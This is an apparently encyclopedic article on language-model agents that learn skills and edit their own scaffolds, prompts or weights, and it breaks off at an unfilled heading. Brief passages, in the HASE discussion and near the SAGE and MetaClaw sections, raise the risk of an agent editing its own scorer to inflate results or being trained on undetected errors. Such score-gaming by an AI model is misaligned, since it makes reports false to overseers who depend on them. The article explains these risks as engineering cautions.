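# AI agents that learn skills and rewrite their own scaffolds

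## What it means for an agent to learn from its own work

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model decides, step by step, what to do next, such as which file to open, which search to run or which record to change. Most agents start every job with the same knowledge, however many similar jobs they have done. Some keep part of what they learn by storing procedures that worked, writing tools for themselves, turning past mistakes into instructions, or editing the prompts and code that run them. Research on these agents is recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on agents whose stored procedures change over time, of which two are from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

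### A model inside a scaffold

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. The text available to it on one call is its context, and the context window is the most it can take in, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A surrounding program assembles the context from instructions, documents and earlier messages, and lists the available tools, such as a database query or a spreadsheet editor. When the model outputs a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop ends when the task is complete or the program reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools by itself in a loop.

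Anthropic's December 2024 post *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps. In a workflow, a programmer has fixed the steps in code. An invoice workflow would always extract the total, look up the purchase order and compare the two. An agent that found a mismatch could decide to search the mailbox for a revised order, then read the results before choosing its next step.

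The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory and control code. It supplies much of what the model reads. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the message a user types is only a small part of the context that Claude receives. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and Σ is the scaffold. Anything an agent keeps from its work must therefore be stored in θ or Σ.

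### Why each episode starts from the same place

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the final result. Its trajectory is the record of its observations, actions, tool outputs and outcome. An agent adapts constantly within an episode. If a query fails, the error message enters the context and the next query is usually better. Ren and colleagues call this working state X and leave it out of the definition of the agent, since the scaffold normally discards it when the task ends. The next episode then starts with the same θ and Σ. *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, points out that without some added mechanism, an agent is no more capable on its hundredth attempt at a task than on its first, and any difference in score is due to chance.

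The same gap occurs within a single large project. A project too big for one context window has to run over several sessions, and each session begins with no memory of the last. Anthropic's engineers call this the core challenge for long-running agents, in a passage that appears in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem*.

A saved trajectory affects a later episode only if some of it gets back into the context window. The hosted service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, for example, keeps a full log of every session outside the window, and the scaffold can fetch slices of it. Even a million-token window fills up, as Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents*, and performance declines well before the limit. Engineers call this decline context rot. As the number of tokens in the window grows, the model recalls each one less accurately. Anthropic traces this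 to the design of the transformer, the architecture behind these models, in which every token can attend to every other, so that n tokens make n² pairs. Training data also contains more short sequences than long ones. An agent with a hundred old invoice trajectories pasted into its context would therefore make poor use of them, so something has to choose what to keep and in what form.

### From notes to weights

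The shallowest change an agent can make is to its notes. In a demonstration Anthropic describes, a Claude model playing Pokémon kept tallies over thousands of game steps, mapped the regions it had explored, and recorded which attacks worked on which opponents. After each context reset, it read its notes and continued playing.

A skill goes further than a note because it is a stored procedure that the agent can reuse in later tasks. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stores its skills as short programs. Other systems store them as written instructions, often in a folder format called SKILL.md, or even as weights. Agents can also write tools. In LATM, also from 2023, a model writes a Python function for a type of task, and the function must pass a unit test (a small program that checks its output against known answers) before it is used. The difference between a skill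 and a tool is small, and Li bases it on who maintains the function. It is a tool if a developer supplies and updates it, and a skill if the agent wrote it, revises it from experience and checks it before reuse. By that definition, LATM's functions are skills too.

An agent can also change its prompts, the standing instructions the model receives on every run. Cognizant built a network of agents to manage a simulated amusement park. After each episode, the scaffold scored the run and rewrote the strategy documents the agents work from, while the models' weights stayed fixed. Reward rose from 12,121 in the first episode to 483,019 in the seventh. These are the company's own figures for seven runs of one game, so they are weak evidence that such a rise would repeat or carry over to other work.

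A change to the workflow alters which parts of a system do what, and in what order. In *Toward Self-Evolving Data Agents for Autonomous Data Analysis*, Zhu and Chen (2026) let an automatic process redesign a data-analysis system. The resulting design has separate sub-agents for supplying background knowledge, planning, running tools, verifying results and tidying up the answer. The system's score rose from 0.356 to 0.717, but Zhu and Chen concluded from comparisons with stronger models that the model's strength matters as well as the structure around it.

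An agent can make a deeper change by rewriting the code that runs it. This idea is decades older than language models. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as pieces of Lisp code, and it generated, altered and tested new ones. Ren and colleagues point out that it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules by hand. A modern coding agent can change the files of its own scaffold in a similar way.

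Finally, an agent can learn by changing its model's weights. *Co-Evolving Model Weights, Harness, and Task Solutions* presents HASE, a framework in which one model's weights change together with its solutions and selected parts of its scaffold. The model may edit prompts and memory formatting freely, but its edits to validators and scorers, which define what counts as a good answer, stay tied to real-world feedback. This precaution makes sense because a model that could freely edit its own scorer could raise its score without doing anything better.

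This ordering is rough, since one careless line in a prompt can alter more behaviour than a new tool. Still, Ren and colleagues find a real divide between scaffold and weights. Scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to reverse, while weight changes are slow and expensive and affect behaviour broadly. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) starts from the point that a company renting a model from a supplier can often change only the scaffold.

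### The learning loop

The learning cycle is much the same however deep the change goes. The agent acts, and the system collects evidence of the results, proposes a change, tests it and adds it to a store. The agent retrieves the change in later episodes, and a person or an automated process repairs or removes it if it stops working. Li divides the cycle into eight stages, adding separate ones for organising the store, for moving skills between agents or into weights, and for keeping records.

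Suppose a company uses an agent to reconcile supplier invoices with purchase orders and bank payments. In March the agent finds an invoice for £4,180 from a paper supplier and a payment of only £3,930, and it reports an underpayment of £250. An accountant corrects the report, because the supplier had issued a separate credit note for £250 and the company had paid the right amount. The system can now use the agent's trajectory, its wrong answer and the accountant's correction as evidence to learn from.

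Next, the agent, or a second model that reads its trajectories, drafts a skill, such as "before comparing totals, look for credit notes from the same supplier in the past 60 days and subtract them". A draft can easily be too narrow ("subtract £250 for this supplier") or too broad. IBM's *ALTK Evolve*, a framework for adding this kind of learning to existing agents, favours general rules over one-off recipes when it searches trajectories. It keeps a rule only after weighing how often it applies, how much it matters and how confident the system is in it.

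The credit-note skill is still a candidate. To test it, the builder runs the agent with and without the skill on 200 old invoices that the accountants have already settled. The model that drafted the skill has never seen these invoices, so they show whether the rule works beyond the case that prompted it. Such tasks are called held-out tasks. The first version fixes nine errors and introduces three, because it subtracts some credit notes that belong to other invoices. A revised version, which subtracts a credit note only if it cites the invoice number, fixes eight errors and introduces none. Since a model's output varies from run to run, the builder repeats the comparison five times before trusting the result.

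Admission is the decision to let the skill into the store that later episodes use. A fixed rule, a model acting as judge, or a person can make that decision. Li regards the boundary between candidate and admitted skills as the most important in the cycle, because models can easily generate plausible skills and the store improves only if something filters them. The store should also record why the skill was admitted, including the March episode, the accountant's correction, and the test results, because whoever reviews the skill a year later will need them.

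In April another invoice arrives from a supplier that issues credit notes. The scaffold compares the task with the descriptions in its store, finds the skill and puts its text into the context. The March mistake affects the agent's work only once that text is in the context. IBM's framework likewise inserts only the guidance that fits the current tools and task. IBM reports from its own measurements that this raised completion on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks carried out through app interfaces, by 8.9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 on the hardest tasks.

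In September, the paper supplier installs a new billing system that deducts credits on the invoice itself but still sends the credit notes. The skill now subtracts each credit twice, and the agent starts to report overpayments that never happened. Someone has to narrow the skill, rewrite it or delete it. Li lists ten possible edits to a store, including refining a skill, merging duplicates, splitting a skill that has grown too large and pruning one that is no longer useful.

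Commercial products already run parts of this cycle. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that searches past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful methods, then updates the agents' memory. It can draw on up to 100 past sessions, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, and it builds a new memory while leaving the old one intact. Developers can review the changes first or let them take effect automatically, but Anthropic mentions no test that automatic changes must pass first. One customer, the legal AI company Harvey, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests, but Anthropic gives no details of the tasks or the comparison.

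### Better at the work, or better at improving

The credit-note skill makes the agent better at reconciling invoices but does not change how it drafts and tests skills, so its next proposal is as likely to fail as the last. Suppose the agent then edits its own drafting instructions so that it proposes a rule only after three similar corrections. If its later proposals pass the held-out test more often, the agent has become better at improving. Ren and colleagues call a skill that acts on the task "object-level" and one that acts on the agent's own configuration "meta-level". Having a meta-level skill is weak evidence that an agent has become better at improving, which has to be judged by the quality of its later changes.

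Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is the extreme case of this idea. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. Practical agents use tests instead of proofs, and their results so far are modest. In a survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but finds no demonstration of improvement that reliably accelerates.

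Training a new model is a separate process, in which engineers at an AI company choose the data, schedule the training and release new weights to every customer. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes the two by who drives the change, regardless of the algorithm, so an agent that updates its weights from its own experience still counts as self-evolving. For the invoice company, a new model may be better at arithmetic and at reading scanned documents, but it will have no information about the paper supplier's credit notes unless the scaffold provides it.

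Some of what a scaffold contains will also stop being useful when the model changes. A lesson about the paper supplier should still apply, but a workaround for one model's quirks may not. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, and added context resets to compensate. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported removing more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its more advanced models.

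### What a buyer, builder or overseer needs to find out

Frequent changes to an agent's store of skills are not evidence that the agent has improved. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite expert-written skills with no task, run or judgment to guide them. Every model did worse with the rewritten skills on every benchmark. On SkillsBench, scores fell by an average of 15 percentage points after thirty rounds. The skills became more like what each model would have written unaided, losing the experts' additional knowledge first.

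Adding a test helps only if it can distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Kan Ren (2026) examined seven methods of improving agents on six models, using more than ten million model calls. Some candidate changes were helpful, but selecting by score was no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones. Competing methods usually differed by a few percentage points, which was less than the difference between two runs of the same method. A buyer who sees a single before-and-after figure should ask how much the "before" figure changes when the vendor reruns the same test.

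The resources that learning takes are easy to underestimate. Testing the revised credit-note skill meant running 200 invoices five times with the skill and five times without it, or 2,000 episodes for one rule. Drafting takes model calls, corrections take accountants' time, and every skill the scaffold retrieves uses some of the context window. In return, a learning agent may save money on each later task. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese company Rakuten credits the product with 97% fewer first-pass errors at 27% lower cost. This is a customer's statement in a product announcement, which doesn't explain how the figures were measured or whether the 27% saving accounts for the cost of the learning itself.

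Whether people can inspect and undo a change depends largely on where the agent stored it. An accountant can read the credit-note skill and object to it, and a programmer can compare two versions of a tool, but nobody can read a change in the weights that way. An overseer has to test the model's behaviour and infer what changed. Anthropic stores its agents' memories as files, logs which agent and session each one came from, and lets developers restore an earlier version. With such a log, the invoice company could switch off the faulty skill within minutes of finding the fault, but the false overpayment reports from September would still be in the accounts, and someone would have to search the trajectories for them.

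## Code, written instructions or weights as the form of a skill

The invoice company could store its credit-note rule as a paragraph of instructions, as a Python function that finds the notes and subtracts them, or as a change to the model's weights. Researchers use the word "skill" for all of these. Li counts six meanings in current papers: executable programs, lessons in plain language, packages in the SKILL.md format, small trained additions to a model's weights, saved records of past cases, and labels for what an agent can do. Li treats the records and the labels as borderline because the ways to edit and check them are limited.

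*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), regardless of its form. The applicability condition C tests whether the skill suits the current situation and goal. The policy π picks the next action from what the agent has observed so far, and it can also call another skill. The termination condition T determines when the skill has finished. The interface R consists of the skill's name, its inputs and what it returns. For the credit-note rule, C could be "the invoice and payment totals differ" and π could be the search and subtraction. T would be "the agent has checked every note that cites the invoice", and R would take an invoice number and return a corrected total. The definition excludes a single web-search tool, because it involves no decisions once the agent has called it, and a plan, because it lasts for only one session.

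The table adapts Li's comparison of the forms and gives instructions with attached scripts a row of their own.

| Form | Can the agent run it? | Can a person read it? | Can someone edit one skill alone? | Does it move to another model? | How can a builder test it before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | Yes, with some programming knowledge | Yes | Yes, if the new agent can call the same software | Unit tests, or a rerun of a task |
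| Written instructions | No, the model has to interpret them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through trial episodes |
| Instructions with scripts | The scripts only | Yes | Yes, but text and scripts must agree | The text yes, the scripts as for code | Unit tests for the scripts, trial episodes for the text |
| Weights | Only through the model they were trained for | No | No | No | Tests of the model's behaviour |

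*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts skills by whether the main instructions come with more text, code, or both. Attached text, such as a worked example, adds no software to maintain. Attached code makes a repeated step reliable, but someone has to track its versions, test it and update the other software it depends on. A skill with both takes the most upkeep because the text and code must also match. For example, if a programmer changes a credit-note script to look back 90 days instead of 60 but doesn't update the instructions, the agent may tell an accountant the wrong period.

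### SKILL.md packages and staged loading

Anthropic designed a folder format for such mixed skills and made it an open standard in December 2025, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. Each skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a short block of labelled fields. Anthropic's documentation for the format, *Agent Skills*, requires two fields, a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The instructions follow as ordinary text, and the folder can also hold reference documents, templates and scripts. The description has to state what the skill does and when to use it, so it serves as Jiang and colleagues' condition C. No field corresponds to T, so an author who wants a stopping rule has to write it into the instructions.

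The scaffold loads the package in stages, a design that Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. At startup it puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. When a request matches a description, the model runs a command that reads the full SKILL.md into the context. It opens the other files only if the task needs them. Anthropic's PDF skill keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, so an agent that only has to extract text never reads them. The package also includes a Python script that lists a form's fields. The model runs the script and reads its output without loading the code into the context.

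Anthropic's guidance is about 100 tokens for a skill's name and description and under 5,000 for its instructions. An agent with 100 skills starts with about 10,000 tokens of descriptions. Loading all the instructions as well could add up to 500,000 tokens, half of a million-token window. With staged loading, the agent loads only the instructions it needs, so a task that uses one skill takes at most about 15,000 tokens and a task that uses three takes at most about 25,000. The saving is smaller when the instructions are shorter. *Developer's Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills* (Nigam and Saboo, 2026), for Google's agent toolkit, gives the example of ten skills that would take 10,000 tokens in a single prompt but take 1,000 at startup with staged loading.

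Skill descriptions totaling 10,000 tokens impose a context penalty on every model call, even when the agent uses no skill, although Anthropic writes that users can install many skills without such a penalty. The model also has to choose skills from their descriptions alone, so a skill with a vague description may never load.

Staging saves tokens, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the skills for 82 tasks in two layouts with the same content: one long file, or a short main file with supporting files. GPT-5.4 attempted each task five times with each layout. It passed 42.0% of attempts with the long file and 46.1% with the staged version, compared with 29.0% without a skill. The 4.1-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of ±6.0 points, so the true effect could be zero. With the staged version, the agent opened an average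 of 3.85 skill files or other resources per attempt instead of 1.18, and consulted them later in the task. This tended to help with code repair and security, but not where success depended on exact numbers or file formats.

### Programs and text workflows on web tasks

Two systems from Carnegie Mellon University learn the same web tasks, one by storing text and the other by storing code. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes the text system, AWM. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, the model extracts sub-tasks that are likely to recur and replaces specific details with placeholders, so that a search for "dry cat food" becomes a search for any product. AWM adds the resulting workflow, a description followed by a series of steps, to the text the agent reads on later tasks for the same website. New workflows can build on old ones.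 On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name and later used those steps in a workflow for finding a place's postcode.

AWM, using GPT-4, completed 35.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses simulated websites. The best earlier agent without human-written workflows completed 23.5%.

In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) store skills as Python functions instead of text. Their system, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), adds each function to the list of actions the agent can take, so that one call to a product-search function replaces a click, some typing and a key press. Before adding new functions, ASI tests them on the task they came from. It rewrites the original trajectory so that calls to the functions replace the clicks they cover, then deletes everything after the last such call, because the original final step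 would send the user the right answer even if the functions had done nothing. The agent restarts the task, runs the shortened trajectory and has to finish the task itself. ASI adds the functions only if a model acting as judge accepts the result, the run used at least one new function, and every call to a function changed the web page.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the agent completed 32.7% of WebArena tasks without learning, 36.3% with AWM and 40.4% with ASI. ASI's gains were 7.7 percentage points over no learning and 4.1 over AWM, which the paper's abstract reports as relative gains of 23.5% and 11.3%. ASI also averaged 5.0 steps per task, compared with 5.9 for AWM.

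A further experiment on the shopping site separated the effect of the check from the effect of running code. The success rate was 32.6% with unchecked text workflows. It rose to 39.0% when the researchers translated functions that had passed the check into text and put them in the agent's memory, and to 40.1% when they gave the agent the same functions as actions. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the check. The check was strict, and ASI's functions passed it 15.6% of the time, while AWM added new workflows 31.4% of the time. The unchecked workflows often mixed separate jobs, such as searching for a product and adding it to a wish list, or kept details of the task they came from. However, AWM scored 34.8% on the same site in the main comparison, so about two points of the apparent gain could be noise.

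The check reruns only the task that produced a function, so it can't show whether the function works on other tasks. Another limitation is that the same model wrote the functions, ran them and judged the result.

Code can break when its surroundings change. One of ASI's functions sorted products by choosing from a drop-down menu, but it failed on the retailer Target's real website, where sorting opens a sidebar. The agent could often tell that such functions wouldn't work and rarely tried them. In small tests of ten tasks per site, ASI still did better than AWM on Target (90% against 80%) and Reddit (76.7% against 56.7%), while AWM was slightly ahead on Google Maps (100% against 93.3%).

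### Learning into the weights

A skill stored as text or code stays outside the model. Finetuning instead puts the skill in the weights by training them further on a small set of new examples. Many systems finetune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own finetuning data. They call the system SEAL and the data, sometimes with training settings, a "self-edit", although it does not edit a prompt or file. SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit that lists the passage's implications. Finetuning on this list changes the model's weights, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop compares several self-edits for each passage. The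 one that improves the answers most gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and the model trains on the winners. This approximately maximises the average reward over passages, so the model gradually learns to write self-edits that improve its answers.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any finetuning and 33.5% after finetuning on the passage alone. Adding implications that the model wrote before any reinforcement learning raised this to 39.7%. Using implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, instead raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the small model's own self-edits gave 47.0%. SEAL's prompt template still specified the kind of notes to write, but in a follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model designs the template too.

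These results concern facts more than skills, but a second SEAL experiment is closer to learning a procedure. A model with one billion weights chose how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and how to train on them. After reinforcement learning, its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

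SEAL's method is also slow. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, so a round with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage would take two to three hours if the evaluations ran one after another. The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and an invoice agent would need something similar for each lesson.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to use a skill library that stays outside its weights, as in SAGE and SkillRL. The agent attempts tasks with the library available, and a scorer rewards the results. Training then makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely, including which skill to call. SAGE's skills are Python functions, and Li lists the reward from the environment as the check on them. Li also finds that the quality of the verifier matters for this kind of training, as one would expect when the weights change to favor whatever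 the scorer rewards.

A larger obstacle to learning on the job is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys earlier knowledge or abilities. Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages, updated the model after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse, although it never collapsed completely. The old and new knowledge share the same weights, and nothing in SEAL's training rewards the model for keeping the old.

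Engineers who train a model before release can mix old material with new and test the result widely. A deployed agent has to learn from tasks as they arrive, and any update to its weights could damage something it already does well. Checking for this damage takes more tests after each update. If each lesson has one test and the builder repeats all the tests so far after every update, 100 updates require 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 tests. These would still miss damage to abilities the model had before deployment. Adding an instruction file may distract the agent, but it doesn't change the other files.

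### Learning at two speeds

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines quick changes to written instructions with slower changes to weights. When enough failed trajectories have accumulated, a language model reads them and writes new instructions, such as a reminder to verify a file path before reading the file. These take effect on the next task. Separately, MetaClaw trains a LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning, using another model's scores of the agent's work. Loading the new weights briefly interrupts the service, so the system trains only when the user seems to be away. It checks for set sleeping hours, 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or a meeting in the user's calendar.

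The two processes can interfere with each other. Suppose the invoice agent's failure in March leads to the credit-note skill. The March trajectory still has a low score, and training on it would penalise the model for an error that the skill already prevents. MetaClaw therefore labels every trajectory with the version of the skill library in use, and discards older trajectories from the training data whenever the library changes. But training needs a minimum number of trajectories, so an agent that often adds skills might rarely collect enough.

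Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on 934 questions over 44 simulated working days. The accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.5 rose from 21.4% to 40.6%, close to the 41.1% that GPT-5.2 achieved without MetaClaw. Written skills alone improved accuracy by at most 32% in relative terms, which would take Kimi-K2.5 to about 28%, so most of its gain appears to depend on the weight training. The team designed both the system and the benchmark, and in the 30-day part each question comes with the result of the previous one, which is prompter feedback than many real jobs provide.

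Version stamps remove outdated trajectories, but they do not detect bad skills. MetaClaw's update rule only adds skills to the library. If a wrong skill is added, the agent follows it, and the resulting trajectories enter the training data with a current stamp. In September, for example, the credit-note skill subtracts every credit twice. If the scorer misses the error, training on those episodes teaches the model to subtract twice, and deleting the skill file afterwards does not remove that behavior from the weights. This is an inference from how the training works, and the effect's size would depend on how many errors the scorer catches. A builder can reduce the risk by training only on episodes whose skills have passed a held-out test and by keeping the previous adapter for rollback.

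### Choosing a form

Written instructions suit procedures that change often or that people outside engineering need to check. They take little effort to draft, so they can be worthwhile even for a task that comes up a few times a month. Nigam and Saboo recommend that a person review any skill file an agent generates, which is practical only if the reviewer understands the text.

Code makes more sense for a step that recurs often, rarely changes and has a clearly right answer, such as reading the bank's payment file. Code is harder to produce, since a system with ASI's pass rate of 15.6% needs about six attempts for each success, but a working function saves steps every time the agent calls it. Reviewers have to read the scripts in a SKILL.md package as well as the main file, because the instructions may not describe everything the code does.

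Training a skill into the weights is easiest to justify for habits that help with almost every task and will stay useful for a long time, such as checking that a file exists before reading it. It requires many trajectories, a reliable scorer and broad tests for forgetting. Training is a poor choice for a rule about one supplier, or for any decision that an auditor must be able to trace to a written rule. For the credit notes, the company would probably do best with a short instruction on when to look for them and when to ask an accountant, plus a script that matches the invoice numbers and does the subtraction.

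## Skills learned by trial and error, from early reinforcement learning to robots

Researchers worked on reusable skills long before language models, because reinforcement learning works poorly when tasks are long and rewards are rare. The agent learns which actions to prefer only from the rewards that follow them. For example, a delivery robot might have to cross three rooms to reach its charger, moving one floor tile at a time. The trip takes at least 24 moves, and the only reward is 1 for arriving. If the robot starts with random moves, it will wander for a long time before it first reaches the charger. Until then, it has no evidence that any move is better than another.

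### Options

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed giving such an agent longer actions, called options. An option is a triple (I, π, β), where I is the set of states in which the agent may start the option, π is the policy it follows while the option runs, and β gives the probability of stopping in each state. For the option "go to the east door", I contains every tile in the room, π moves the agent towards the door, and β is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere. Li traces the previous section's four-part definition of a skill to this triple; the fourth part, the interface, came later.

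The agent can learn the value of a whole option as if it were a single action. If an option o starts in state s and ends k moves later in state s′, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, o) towards

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′),

where each r is the reward for one move, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over the options available in s′. Say each room takes eight moves to cross, γ is 0.95, and each new estimate replaces the old one. After the first successful trip, the last option has a value of 0.95⁷, or 0.70. On the second trip the middle option gets 0.95⁸ × 0.70 = 0.46, and on the third trip the first option gets 0.31. The robot now has a useful estimate at its starting point after three trips. With single moves and the same kind of update, the estimate spreads back one tile per trip and needs 24.

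Always finishing an option can also waste steps. If someone moves the charger to the middle of a room, a robot that does this will walk past it to the door. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent never lowers its expected reward by dropping an option partway when switching has a higher value. But a person still had to supply the options, and so had to know in advance that reaching doors would be useful.

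### Discovering skills that nobody has named

Konidaris and Barto (2009) introduced skill chaining, which builds skills, called options, backwards from the goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal and trains a classifier to recognise the states from which that option usually succeeds. Those states become the target of a second option, and the process repeats until the chain covers the agent's starting state. The agent must reach the goal at least once before the chain can begin, so the method makes better use of rare rewards but does not solve the problem of finding the first one.

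In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2017), Bacon, Harb and Precup dropped explicit targets. A programmer chooses only the number of options, and the agent learns their policies and stopping rules together, through small adjustments that raise expected reward. Training makes an option more likely to stop where switching to another is worth more than continuing. Without a correction, options tend to shrink to single moves, because an agent with good estimates loses nothing by choosing again at every step. To counter this, the researchers added a small bonus for continuing an option.

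DIAYN, short for "diversity is all you need", does without any task reward. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2019) give the agent a skill number z, drawn at random at the start of each episode, and train one policy that takes z as an input. The objective is to maximise

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S),

where I is mutual information, how much one quantity reveals about another, and H is entropy, a measure of randomness. The first term rewards skills that lead to recognisably different states S, and the second rewards varied actions A. The third penalises skills that an observer could tell apart only by their actions, so the skills have to differ in where they take the agent.

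In practice, a second network, the discriminator, looks at the current state and guesses the skill number. The reward at each step is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the chance of drawing that skill. With 50 equally likely skills, a guess at chance level earns 0, and a discriminator that is 90% sure of the right answer gives the agent about 3.8. Trained this way, a simulated running figure learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips, although nobody had rewarded any of these.

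However, this reward doesn't measure whether a skill is useful. A robot arm could hold its hand at 50 different heights, earn almost the full reward and never touch a cup. The number of distinguishable behaviours also grows quickly with the size of the body, and few of them help with any given job. Eysenbach and colleagues had this problem with a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to visit a series of points. They got better results when they gave the discriminator only the position of the ant's body, which in effect built in the assumption that location matters.

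Options and their successors are policies for a single environment. Li contrasts them with the skills in today's agent stores, which people can edit and agents can share.

### Earlier tasks as a resource for later ones

In the mid-1990s Sebastian Thrun asked whether a robot that faces many tasks over its lifetime could learn the later ones from less data, which he called lifelong learning. His paper *Is Learning the n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning the First?* (1996) tested this on recognising objects in camera images. With one positive and one negative example of a new object, standard methods were right about 60% of the time. Methods that had first used images of other objects to learn which differences between pictures matter were right about 75% of the time. They carried this knowledge over as a learned measure of similarity or a set of features, which was hard to inspect and impossible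 to call by name.

DreamCoder, by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), stores its knowledge as a library of program functions. It repeats a cycle of one "awake" phase and two "sleep" phases. While awake, it searches for short programs that solve a batch of tasks, using a neural network to suggest which functions to try first. In the first sleep phase, it looks for code that its solutions share, including code that becomes visible only after rewriting them, and turns it into new functions. It keeps a function if adding it reduces the combined length of the library and all the solutions. In the second sleep phase, it trains the network on past solutions and on problems it invents by running random programs from the library.

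Compression makes later searches shorter. On list-processing tasks, DreamCoder built a function for the largest element, used it to build one for the nth largest, and used that to sort a list. A blind search would have had no realistic chance of finding the sorting program written in the original primitives. On 108 text-editing problems from a program-synthesis competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after practising on 128 other tasks, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Every task came with input-output examples, so checking a solution took a fraction of a second and gave a definite answer.

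### Libraries and imitation on robots

Tziafas and Kasaei (2024) applied DreamCoder's cycle to robot arms in *Lifelong Robot Library Learning* (LRLL). A language model writes control code for tabletop tasks and proposes further tasks to practise in a simulator. In a sleep phase, it rewrites the programs that worked into new library functions. LRLL shares much of its method with Voyager's skill library in Minecraft, but Tziafas and Kasaei also transferred their library from the simulator to a real arm.

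BOSS, from *Bootstrap Your Own Skills* by Zhang and colleagues (2023), stores trained policies instead of code. It starts with short household skills learned from demonstrations, such as picking up a cup. After each skill, a language model suggests the next one, and the agent practises the sequence by reinforcement learning. A sequence that works becomes a new named skill. Unlike skill chaining, which worked backwards from a known goal, BOSS uses the language model's general knowledge of households to narrow down which combinations to practise.

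Other robot systems learn mainly by imitation. LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, has 130 simulated arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations of each. Separate groups of tasks vary the objects, their positions or the goal, so researchers can see what kind of knowledge carries over. In LIBERO's experiments, plain finetuning on one task after another helped with new tasks more than methods designed for lifelong learning did. Those methods mainly guard against catastrophic forgetting, which seems to have reduced their ability to learn.

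LOTUS, by Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), learns separate skills from demonstrations. It uses a pretrained vision model to cut each demonstration into segments and groups similar segments together. If a segment from a new task fits an existing group, it updates the policy for that skill; otherwise it starts a new skill. A controller learns which skill to run when. To limit forgetting, LOTUS also replays some old demonstrations during training. Its success rate was more than 11% above the best earlier methods. Because it groups segments by appearance, it can put together two motions that look alike but need different amounts of force.

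Google DeepMind's RoboCat (2023) collects extra training data by itself. People first give 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task or with a new arm. A copy of the model finetunes on these demonstrations and then practises an average of about 10,000 times. Its attempts join the training data for the next version of the general model. The first version succeeded 36% of the time on unfamiliar tasks after 500 demonstrations of each. A later version more than doubled that rate, but it had also trained on a wider range of tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the self-generated data. RoboCat also picked up gears 86% of the time with a new three-fingered arm after 1,000 demonstrations.

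### Robots that learn from deployment

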